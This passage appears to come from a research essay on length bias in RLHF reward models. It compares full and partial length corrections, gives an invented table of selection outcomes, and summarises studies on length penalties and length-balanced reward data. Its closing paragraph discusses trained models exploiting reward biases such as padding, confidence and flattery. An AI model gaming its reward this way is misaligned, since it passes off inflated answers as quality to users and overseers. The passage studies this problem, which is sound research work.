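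QGLAS also does not correct length bias in the reward model, because it uses that model's score as its measure of quality. If padding raises that score, a padded answer can still get a positive advantage, and a concise one can still get a negative advantage and no bonus. The method is useful for saving tokens because it does not require deciding how much of the credit for length is deserved.

### Too large a correction, or the wrong one?

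A length correction can make answers worse because it is too large or because it removes reward that was partly deserved, as when longer answers are more complete. Lamparth and colleagues propose telling these cases apart by subtracting a fraction of the fitted length term and trying several fractions. If some partial correction gives better answers than no correction, they attribute the harm to too large a correction. If none does, they attribute it to the removal of an informative part of length.

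An invented example shows what such a test can detect. A reward model's score is the sum of 0.5 × length and other aspects of quality, which are unrelated to length. Length and these other aspects each have a standard deviation of one, and a developer picks the highest-scoring of several answers. The figures give the average quality of the chosen answer, relative to that of an answer chosen without regard to length.

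| Situation | No correction | 40% of the correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length deserves no credit, but the fitted slope is 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Length deserves 0.3 of its 0.5, and the fitted slope is 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Length deserves all of its 0.5, and the fitted slope is 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The full correction does harm in all three situations. The developer can identify the third by trying partial corrections, because there every reduction in the credit for length makes the choices worse. A partial correction helps in both of the others, so to tell them apart the developer would also need to check how much credit for length remains at the best correction strength, for example by adding details to some answers and padding to others. The remaining credit would be almost zero in the first situation and 0.3 in the second.

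Some published results come close to this test. Lamparth and colleagues trained with two penalties, and neither improved accuracy, but even the smaller one may have been several times the reward model's own slope. They did not vary the strength of post-hoc calibration. Weng and colleagues tried a range of strengths for GR³ and GRLC on Qwen3-4B. None matched quality-only training, and the shortfall grew as the output got shorter. This suggests that those penalties removed something useful, although GPT-4.1 judged two of the three benchmarks and may favour longer answers.

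Singhal and colleagues balanced a reward model's training data by length, and their results are harder to attribute to an excessive correction. For the RLCD dialogues, the correlation between length and reward barely fell, from 0.67 to 0.62, yet simulated annotators preferred the language model trained with this reward model to the standard one only 44% of the time. For the Stack questions, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting language model won 57% of the time. The reward models became less accurate in both settings, by 6.9 and 8.1 points, so lower accuracy alone does not explain why only one of the language models got worse.

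Varying the strength of the length adjustment also cannot rule out that the model has learned to exploit another bias in the reward scores. To check, researchers would have to measure features such as confidence, flattery and formatting in the trained model's answers at each strength, and measure quality independently. In the training experiment with Llama, they could also score confident and hedged versions of the same answers, matched for length, to see whether confident wording raised the score after the adjustment had reduced the reward for length.
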